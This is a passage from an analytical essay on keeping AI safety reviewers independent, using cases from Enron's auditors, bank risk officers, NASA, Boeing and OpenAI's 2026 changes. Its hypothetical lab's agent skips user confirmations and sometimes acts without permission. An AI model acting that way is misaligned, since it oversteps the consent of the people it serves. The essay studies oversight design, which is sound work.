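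Choosing reviewers of good character helps prevent lying but not bias, because biased reviewers believe what they say. In 2000 a representative of the accounting profession told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the profession's members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may well have believed it. Doctors also deny that gifts from drug companies affect their judgment, despite ample evidence that the gifts do.

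The evidence from real audits is less clear than the theory. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether large consulting fees made auditors more lenient, and Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. The critic Nelson wanted more data before any reform. In reply, *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) argued that doing nothing was the greater risk. The choice is easier for an AI company than it was for a whole profession, because changing how the company assigns a few reviewers takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

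### Arthur Andersen and Carl Bass

Carl Bass was a partner at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. He belonged to the Professional Standards Group, in-house experts who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions. Like a safety reviewer, he had no product to sell, but he judged the plans of people his employer depended on. Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office.

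Bass had been objecting to Enron's accounting since 1999, according to congressional documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. The most serious dispute concerned the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its reported results. In early 2001, two of them were in trouble. Enron wanted to avoid reporting a $300 million loss by accounting for all four together, so that the two healthy ones could cover the others. Bass and a colleague concluded that each entity had to be accounted for separately. Andersen's Enron audit team, led by David Duncan, disregarded their advice.

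Enron complained in March 2001 that Bass was too "cynical", and the Professional Standards Group took him off Enron matters. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reports Bass's account of this at Andersen's trial the following year. Duncan told Bass that he had appealed to Enron on his behalf, but Enron's chief accounting officer refused. Enron had also had Bass removed from the audit of one of its subsidiaries in 1999 for being "too rule-oriented". Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note, "Client sees need to replace Carl".

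The Houston auditors also wrote memos that falsely recorded Bass as supporting parts of the Raptors, and corrected them only months later. Bass had never discussed his objections with Enron and wrote that he was "perplexed" that Enron even knew he was involved.

That autumn Andersen decided that Bass had been right. Enron closed the Raptors in October and took a $710 million charge for losses they had hidden, according to a U.S. Senate investigation. It filed for bankruptcy in December.

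Bass's record is disputed. In 2008 the Texas accounting board revoked his licence over Enron audits from 1997 and 1998, although a panel of administrative judges had recommended only a fine and a reprimand, as CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron* reports. One retired professor said Bass deserved a medal instead. An appeals court later let the penalty stand and sent his remaining claims back to a lower court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas court rejects accountants' open meetings act claims*. But the case for protecting a reviewer's assignment holds even if the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Enron got Bass moved because it disliked his answers, and Andersen agreed before anyone had established whether he was wrong.

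An AI company can guard against this by requiring a sponsor who wants a different reviewer to ask in writing. The request goes to whoever assigns the reviewers, who may agree only if the reviewer has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill that the review needs. Calling the reviewer "too cynical" would not be enough. Because this rule covers only assignment to a project, reviewers also need protection against losing their jobs. Bass's experience with the memos is a reason for reviewers to write and sign their own findings.

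### Assignment, terms and transfers

Moore and colleagues proposed that a company's auditor be chosen by the board's audit committee instead of by managers. The client could not dismiss the audit firm during a fixed term of perhaps five years, after which a different firm would take over. Auditors would do no other work for the client, could not take jobs there, and would make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's.

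The nearest equivalent in an AI company is for someone with no stake in launches, such as the board's safety committee, to choose a pool of reviewers, from which names are drawn at random for each project. Suppose the invented laboratory has 12 qualified reviewers. When the chief product officer submits the agent for review, the head of internal audit, who reports to the board, removes anyone who has worked on the agent in the past year and draws four names from the rest. This prevents the officer from picking friendly reviewers and reviewers from earning their next assignment by being agreeable.

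A rota is simpler than a random draw and spreads the work evenly, but a sponsor who knows whose turn is next can time a submission to get a preferred reviewer. Drawing names after submission avoids this. Neither method helps a company with only four reviewers, since all four will judge every project. Such a company could bring in an outsider to repeat part of each review.

Fixed terms matter because a reviewer who needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so reappointment comes up every year. A single three-year term, with a third of the members leaving each year, would remove that pressure while keeping some experienced members on the review body. Three years is a judgment call, as no study has tested different term lengths for safety reviewers.

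Rotating reviewers does little on its own. Studies of mandatory rotation for financial auditors have found mixed results, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors there from filing false reports under the old system. Since 2002, the United States has required the lead partner on an audit to rotate. Moore and colleagues thought this too weak, because the new partner comes from the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. Moving a reviewer between two products under the same chief product officer would be just as weak.

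Reviewers who hope to join the agent team have a reason to stay on good terms with its leader. Andersen and Enron regularly exchanged staff, which gave auditors a common identity with the client and a possible next job. A 12-month wait before reviewers can join any team whose project they have reviewed would remove the most direct temptation, and they could move to other teams at any time. A complete ban on such moves would be too strict for an AI company, where many reviewers are researchers who want to build things again. The same wait should apply to people moving from a project team to the review body, so that nobody judges an agent they have just helped to build. The company also needs to offer promotion within the review body, because otherwise ambitious reviewers can advance only by leaving it.

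### Salaries, bonuses and shares

Reviewers' pay should come from a central budget, and their bonuses should not depend on launches. This rules out company-wide bonuses for meeting product deadlines, as well as anything the sponsor awards personally. The sponsor also should not score reviewers in annual appraisals, though the product team can still report factual errors.

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat is harder to copy. The colleges could produce a second reading within days, but the danger of an AI system may take years to emerge, or may never become clear if the safeguards work. Paying for each problem found would encourage reviewers to exaggerate, and paying for reviews completed on time would encourage them to approve. A company can instead reward work that a colleague can verify. A second team might rerun a random fifth of the tests and check whether the figures match and the report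 included every failure.

Shares are a bigger problem, because many AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only if they stay for a set period. Suppose a reviewer has $1 million of unvested shares and expects a hold on the agent to cut the share price by 2%. She would expect placing the hold to cost her $20,000.

Her shares also give her some reason to be careful, since a disastrous launch would lower their price too. If a disaster would cut the price by 20%, she would lose $200,000. The two losses balance when the chance of disaster is 10%, because 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000. At any lower chance, her shares give her a reason to favour launching. But a 5% chance that the agent will empty customers' accounts could be far too high for the customers, whose losses affect her only as far as they move the share price. Her incentive to launch may in practice be stronger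 than this calculation implies, because people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

The 2% is an assumption. A short delay to a minor product might not affect the share price, and the price may recover before the shares vest. The problem is greatest for a company's most important models, where a delay is most likely to worry investors and a mistake could do the most harm.

Auditing standards forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit. Even so, partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly broke the rule, despite advance warning that regulators would examine their investments, as Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI company that adopts such a rule needs to check holdings and not just ask about them. It also has to replace what the reviewers give up:

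| Arrangement | Reviewer's loss if the price falls 2% | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares and declare them | $20,000 | Declaring the shares does not remove the bias |
| Exchange the shares for $1 million in cash, paid on the same dates | Nothing | The company needs the cash, and the reviewer misses any rise in the price |
| Exchange them for a fund that holds many companies | Almost nothing, unless the fund is full of AI companies | Cost, and tax complications |
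| Keep the shares but stay out of major launches | $20,000 if a colleague places the hold | The company loses a reviewer when it most needs one |

The cash exchange suits a permanent reviewer best. The company should set the exchange price when she joins the review body, before she knows which projects she will judge. Like any employee, she will still care whether the company survives, but a fall in the share price will no longer directly cost her money. If the company is growing fast, it may also have to offer a higher salary to make up for the share gains she expects to miss.

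### When few people have the expertise

The people who know a system best often have the most at stake in it, so choosing reviewers from outside a project often means choosing people who understand it less well. Perhaps only three people at the laboratory fully understand the agent's confirmation step, and all three built it. A biologist drawn by lot might not realise that the agent skipped confirmations only after losing its network connection, a pattern that would suggest both a cause and a fix.

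Companies have also used this argument to protect profitable arrangements. In 2000 Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a letter defending Andersen's double role as Enron's auditor and consultant, which he called "valuable to the investing public". Moore and colleagues report that Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit, had written the letter. Duncan's team knew Enron better than Bass did but still reached the wrong answer about the Raptors.

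The engineers who built the confirmation step can explain it to the reviewers, answer questions in writing and correct mistakes, without having any say in the finding. The draw can also include a reserved seat for someone who knows how AI agents work, even if the other reviewers come from elsewhere. Reviewers can stay longer with a system that takes months to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Moore and colleagues answer that a cosy relationship threatens an audit at least as much as unfamiliarity does, but the results on rotation are too mixed to show which danger is greater.

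Outside specialists could add to a small pool of reviewers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider who could check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They suggest pairing large accounting firms, which know how to run an audit, with organisations such as METR that specialise in testing AI models. Checking compliance is a narrower task than judging a launch, but both tasks face the same shortage of people who understand audits as well as AI.

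Outside reviewers bring security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. They recommend recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Outside reviewers also require money and employees' time, which a small company may not be able to spare.

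If the laboratory cannot find an independent person who understands the confirmation step, it should let one of the builders advise the reviewers, record in the finding that this person has a conflict of interest, and have someone else rerun the trials. It should also start training another expert, because the next version of the agent will raise the same problem.

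## Deciding whom the reviewers report to

The reviewers' manager hires new reviewers, decides how many projects each one takes on and writes the appraisals that lead to promotion. If the manager also wants a project to launch, choosing reviewers at random and paying them a flat salary will only partly protect them.

A company can look for the weak point by tracing the reviewers' and the project team's reporting lines upwards until they meet. The manager at that point can settle a disagreement before anyone more senior hears of it. If the invented laboratory's reviewers work for the chief product officer, the lines meet at the sponsor.

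### Four possible managers

| Reviewers report to | Who sets their budget | Who sets workload and promotion | What information reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product or research | The same executive, from money meant for building | The same executive | Early and detailed, through daily contact with the builders |
| Chief executive | The chief executive, who weighs it against every other department | The chief executive in name, often a deputy in practice | What departments send up, plus whatever the chief executive demands |
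| Separate risk executive | The risk executive, within a total that the chief executive approves | The risk executive | Formal reports, plus whatever the risk executive has the standing to demand |
| Board committee | The committee | A head of review whom the committee appoints | Management's papers, unless the reviewers can open the test records themselves |

Reviewers who work for the product head learn the most. They might hear about the agent's confirmation step in the first week, when it is still easy to change. But on day 18 the chief product officer could give two of them urgent work elsewhere and call it ordinary management. A research head may care less about the launch date, but has often built the model under review and gets the credit if it does well.

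The chief executive outranks every sponsor and can order a reluctant team to hand over its records. However, a chief executive who runs ten other departments has little time for four reviewers, and may pass their appraisals to a deputy who is close to the product team.

A risk executive has time for the job and sees several projects, which makes it easier to spot faults that products share. But the risk executive and the project sponsors still both report up to the chief executive, who can replace a risk executive who objects too often. How much this arrangement helps therefore depends largely on the risk executive's standing.

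If reviewers report to a board committee, no manager oversees both them and the project sponsors. But directors work part-time and cannot judge whether an agent needs four reviewers or six, so they will mostly accept what the head of review tells them. Engineers may also start to treat the reviewers as inspectors and stop mentioning problems to them informally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that does not mean the people who examine the model report to it.

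### Bank risk officers and later losses

The best evidence on a risk executive's standing comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected information to give each of the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) a single score for how it organised its risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, if that officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

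In the published version of 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. These banks also had lower tail risk, which measures how badly a bank's shares do on the worst days of the year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

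Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that the link arose because banks reorganised after losses. But a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer may have contributed little. The score also combines rank, pay and board activity, so a company cannot use it to decide whether its risk executive should report to the chief executive or to the board. Bad loans show up within a few years, but the dangers of an AI system may not.

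The study does give a company reason to be suspicious of a risk executive who has the title without the rank. If the invented laboratory pays its chief product officer $2 million a year and its risk executive $300,000, everyone in a launch meeting can guess that it would be more reluctant to lose the product officer.

### Internal auditors and the board

The usual advice is to give people who check on management a reporting line to the board. The IIA's *About the profession frequently asked questions* recommends two reporting lines for the head of internal audit, one to executive management for support and administration and one, typically, to the board's audit committee for strategic direction. American law pushed companies the same way. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley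 Act of 2002 and related stock exchange rules gave audit committees substantial authority over internal audit.

By 2015, American audit committees had held their new authority for more than a decade, but it had not stopped managers from putting pressure on auditors. The IIA's research foundation surveyed about 500 North American heads of audit for a 2015 study, and 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. Almost half had been told to stay out of an area they considered high-risk. In the IIA's worldwide survey that year, nearly a quarter of internal auditors reported pressure to suppress or substantially alter a valid finding. The 55% figure may cover incidents from an auditor's whole career, and none of these figures measures how many auditors gave in.

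Reporting to the board may even make auditors less frank. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the auditors reported to the audit committee or to management. Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, and they gave lower risk ratings as a result.

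This seems backwards, since the committee is supposed to protect the auditors. One possible explanation is that a committee told of a serious risk will question the executives involved, who can work out who raised it and may still influence the auditor's pay. A manager who receives the same rating can look into it quietly. An auditor may also worry about looking alarmist to directors who see her only a few times a year.

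The result complicates the usual advice because reviewers can be more candid with someone who is less likely to act on their findings. Suppose the four reviewers privately think the agent's risk is high. If they report to the chief product officer, they may write "high" and he may ignore it. If they report to the board, they may write "moderate", and the board may approve the launch in good faith. The agent is launched either way, but in the second case the directors do not know that the reviewers thought the risk was high.

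This was one experiment about fraud, and it measured the auditors' ratings, not what committees or managers did with them. It does not justify putting reviewers back under the sponsor, but it suggests that a company should make other changes when it creates a reporting line to the board. The committee should receive every finding, including passes, so that a serious one does not look like an accusation. The ban on sponsors scoring reviewers should extend to any executive whom a finding might embarrass. Reviewers should also report the measured result before any rating, because "6 skips in 200 trials" is harder to soften than "high".

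Norman and colleagues also tested decomposition, which means breaking the judgment into smaller parts, and it did not bring the benefits they expected. It is therefore doubtful that a longer scoring form would help frightened reviewers.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them.

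The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation depended for its resources on the shuttle programme, which had a schedule to keep. It recommended an independent technical authority to set technical requirements and rule on any request to depart from them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

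NASA adopted the idea and later revised it. Each project now has two lines of authority. The project manager's line covers cost, schedule and results. The other is made up of specialists in engineering, safety and crew health, whose funding does not come from the project. If a specialist and a manager disagree, they can take the question up both lines, as far as the head of the agency.

In 2006, a serious disagreement over launching the shuttle Discovery reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned a part of the fuel tank that might shed foam. Griffin decided to go ahead. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged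 the shuttle.

Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight doesn't show who was right about the risk. The case is better evidence about the reporting line. Two very senior specialists disagreed openly with the head of the agency, he took responsibility for overruling them, and NASA promoted Scolese the following year. Because of their seniority, their experience is only weak evidence of how a junior engineer would have fared.

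The invented laboratory could copy the separate funding fairly easily by fixing the reviewers' budget, including their computing time, once a year, so that the chief product officer could not cut it during a review. But unlike NASA, which Congress funds, the laboratory depends on sales. If several launches are delayed, next year's budget for reviewers may shrink along with everyone else's.

### Boeing's certifiers

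The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees inspect and approve aircraft on its behalf because it does not have enough staff to do all the work. In this role, the employees' duty is to the FAA, but Boeing pays them.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congressional investigators later reported that 39% of those who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million against Boeing, alleging, among other things, that certifiers had reported directly to Boeing managers who did not hold approved positions in the certification unit.

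Boeing reorganised the certifiers' unit, and in 2024 an expert panel required by Congress reported that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference. The panel also found that management could still retaliate against certifiers, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is put on unpaid leave first.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3.1 million in fines, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Most of the violations concerned quality control in factories, so the sum does not show how seriously the FAA took the pressure. It was small for Boeing, equal to about 25 minutes of its 2024 revenue.

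Managers tried to influence the certifiers even though the certifiers had legal backing that AI reviewers mostly lack. When an AI company gives its reviewers a new reporting line, it should therefore transfer decisions about their pay and layoffs at the same time.

### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI brought safety and research closer together. Zeff reported in Wired that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head under Glaese.

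Glaese reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Disputes between the safety teams and the researchers Glaese manages can therefore end with her, and disputes with other researchers may end with Chen. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had merged safety into research. OpenAI had also closed its mission alignment team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, so its closure matters less for launch reviews than the merger does.

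Since the July change in the management of the safety teams, the staff who prepare the Safety Advisory Group's evidence have had a manager who is also responsible for research. The change did not itself alter the group's power over a launch.

News reports disagree about a second change. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its article,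 *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

In both accounts, different senior people are in charge of different dangers, so much of the dispute is about whether this still counts as a team. Who combines the findings matters more. If one specialist found that the hypothetical agent could write malicious software and another found that it sometimes acted without permission, each might judge their own finding a tolerable risk. Someone has to notice that the two faults are worse together. On OpenAI's account, that person is presumably Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

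Chen argued for the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument because some faults are easiest to fix during training, and reviewers who first see the agent on day 18 may only be able to recommend a patch.

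TNW adds that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, and that the people who write the team's assessments may not know the models best. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports directly to top leadership. The shorter release cycles that Chen described make coordination more urgent, but they also strengthen the critics' case, because they make every decision to hold a release more awkward for an executive who has to keep research moving. That conflict is now part of Glaese's job, though she might handle it well. Critics also worry about losing a named team that outsiders could hold responsible for a missed danger.

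That summer's departures make the merger harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics, the chief futurist, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those who left. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If OpenAI's reviews get worse, the loss of experienced people may be as much the cause as the new reporting line.

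OpenAI slowed down its Astra model in August, within weeks of the merger, so delays were still possible under the new structure. But TNW observed that the company had not said who made that decision, so the delay is only weak evidence that the merged teams can still stop something.

### Working inside research, with appraisal outside it

Integrating safety staff into research may help them build a safer model but compromise their judgment of the finished one. A company can address this by having them work inside research every day while someone outside research controls their careers. No study has tested this arrangement for AI reviewers, but it follows NASA in keeping funding separate and is meant to close the gap that the expert panel found at Boeing.

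In the invented laboratory, a head of review would manage all 12 safety specialists. The head of review deals with the chief executive on everyday administration, but the board's safety committee appoints this person and sets the pay. The main decisions would fall as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the research head may do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks while a specialist helps a project | Research head | Set them, within an agreed share of the specialist's time |
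| Yearly budget and computing time for reviews | Board's safety committee | Comment before the committee decides |
| Appraisal, pay and promotion | Head of review | Send written comments on technical work |
| Layoffs and transfers | Head of review, with the committee's agreement | Propose a transfer in writing |
| Pay and dismissal of the head of review | Board's safety committee | Nothing |

Three specialists join the agent team on day 1. On day 6 one of them notices that the agent sometimes treats an old confirmation as permission for a new action, and the engineers correct the fault before it spreads through the rest of the design, which is the early influence Chen wanted. On day 18 the agent still skips 6 confirmations in 200 trials. Four of the other nine specialists judge that result, and the three on the team answer their questions but do not judge it themselves.

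The chief product officer now complains to the research head that the review is taking too long. The research head can change what the three specialists do that week, but cannot reassign the four reviewers, take away their computing time or mark down their appraisals.

Without the agreed share of time, a research head could leave the specialists too busy to review anything. Suppose the laboratory reserves 40% of their time for formal reviews. Twelve people working five days a week then have 24 person-days a week for reviews. A review that takes four people a full week uses 20, so the laboratory can run only one at a time. To launch two products in the same week, it has to start one review earlier or hire more people.

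Appraisals are a weak point in this arrangement because the head of review does not see most of the specialists' daily work and has to ask the people who do. This gives the research head a way to regain influence over the specialists. The head of review should therefore read some of the work directly and collect comments from several engineers. Comments from anyone whose project the specialist has recently put on hold should not count towards the specialist's pay.

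Specialists can also grow loyal to the people they sit beside, even when outsiders control their pay. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards the side they had worked for. The three specialists on the agent team should therefore not vote.

OpenAI has begun to try something similar with outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors get close to the work without being employed by OpenAI, but an organisation that wants to be invited to the next phase still has a reason to please the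 company.

A company with only three safety specialists cannot keep some of them out of a project so that they can review it later. It can still move decisions about their pay and promotion from the product and research heads to a director who has no part in the launch.

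## Protecting reviewers from dismissal and retaliation

Someone more senior can still dismiss reviewers even if the sponsor doesn't control their pay and appraisals. Many employers forbid retaliation (punishing someone for raising a concern), and the law sometimes does too. But a ban helps a reviewer only if somebody can establish why she lost her job.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Suppose one of the four reviewers at the hypothetical laboratory places a hold on the agent on day 18. Four months later the laboratory dismisses her for emailing test records to an outside evaluator without permission, and she did send the email. The laboratory may have dismissed her for that alone, as it would have dismissed an engineer. It may have used the email as a pretext to punish her for the hold. Or an executive who resented the hold may have had the security team search her messages, which turned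 up a real breach that the team would otherwise have missed. In that case the stated reason is true, but she would still have her job if she had approved the agent.

Whether a reviewer was punished for objecting depends on what the employer would have done if she had never objected. Finding out requires comparing her treatment with that of other people who broke the same rule, and only the employer has those records. The records name other employees, and the messages in dispute may contain trade secrets. The employer may therefore be unable to publish the evidence for its defence, even if the defence is good, and outsiders cannot check whether it is.

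The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Suppose a reviewer signs four adverse judgments a year, and people treat any dismissal within 60 days of one as suspicious. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 240 days of the year, so about two-thirds of ordinary dismissals would look like retaliation.

The other reviewers do not see the file either. If they believe, even wrongly, that she lost her job over the hold, they will hesitate to place the next one. Even a justified dismissal can therefore frighten reviewers if the company explains it badly.

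### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Nothing public suggests that any of them had just objected to a particular launch, so the case is less direct than Enron's removal of Carl Bass from its audit.

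OpenAI first accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company later said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

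OpenAI told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Each described a different reason for dismissal:

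- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He got no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
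- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and, on her account, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on the design of OpenAI's models. They had heard rumours inside the company about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never put this allegation to them.

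Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Korbak agrees that he talked to METR a great deal. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still working out its internal policies during it. If so, Korbak could have broken the policy in force in September by doing what was normal practice in August.

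The surrounding events also support more than one explanation. The day after OpenAI halted its new model's rollout in September, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule (described in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The halt suggests that the company was willing to listen to safety staff, but the report suggests that it wasn't. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, so speaking up in public was not enough by itself to get someone fired.

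OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information was involved, who received it or who carried out the investigation. It also has not said whether anyone outside management approved the dismissals, or how it has treated other employees who did similar things. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the company retaliated, enforced its rules fairly or did some of each.

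The effect on colleagues does not depend on the answer. The letter included a warning that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". This claim comes from people with an obvious interest in the dispute, and there is no survey of the remaining staff. But the risk is plausible, because a reviewer who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. It had not done so by November, when METR joined OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, but it does not appear to have published such rules.

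### The executive who opposed erotic content

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal the following month. According to a summary by the broadcaster KFGO, OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

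Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she was dismissed within weeks of her objection and had also raised concerns about child safety. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this sends a message to the employees who remain. They are arguing for stronger whistleblower law, and their article does not establish that OpenAI retaliated.

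This time OpenAI gave a specific reason, but outsiders are hardly better informed. A colleague may have made an honest complaint, and publishing the evidence would expose him. Opposing a product does not excuse discrimination. But an investigator with access to the evidence could find out whether he complained before or after she opposed the product, whether anyone encouraged him, and how the company had handled similar complaints. A complaint he made unprompted, before she opposed the product, would be strong evidence against retaliation.

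A specific accusation may also frighten colleagues more than a vague one, because an employee can explain a "breach of trust" to the next employer more easily than a finding of sexual discrimination.

### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was selling too aggressively for its controls to keep up. HBOS said his departure was part of a reorganisation. It put group risk under a sales executive who, according to Moore, had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS settled Moore's unfair dismissal claim on confidential terms, so no tribunal ruled on why he had lost his job.

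HBOS asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG rejected them, and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, accepted its conclusions. Crosby sat on the regulator's board. KPMG may have been right, but these connections gave Moore's sympathisers a reason not to believe its findings.

HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived only through a takeover and public money. In February 2009, Moore described his dismissal to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then the regulator's deputy chairman, resigned the next day but denied the allegations.

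In 2013, a parliamentary commission examining the bank's failure found that the group risk staff had low status compared with the business divisions, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. These findings support Moore's complaint about how HBOS treated risk management. They do not show that he foresaw the collapse, because he had worried mainly about sales to ordinary customers, while the losses that caused the bank to fail came mostly from corporate lending, foreign business and treasury investments.

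Moore's job was close to that of an AI reviewer, though he was much more senior than most AI reviewers are. The settlement and the choice of investigator are the parts of his case that an AI company can most easily handle differently. If the bank's outside directors had picked a firm that did no other work for the bank, both sides would have given its finding more weight.

### Whistleblower law in California, Europe and Washington

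California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the most advanced models. In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The most developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties.

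| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | Senate bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
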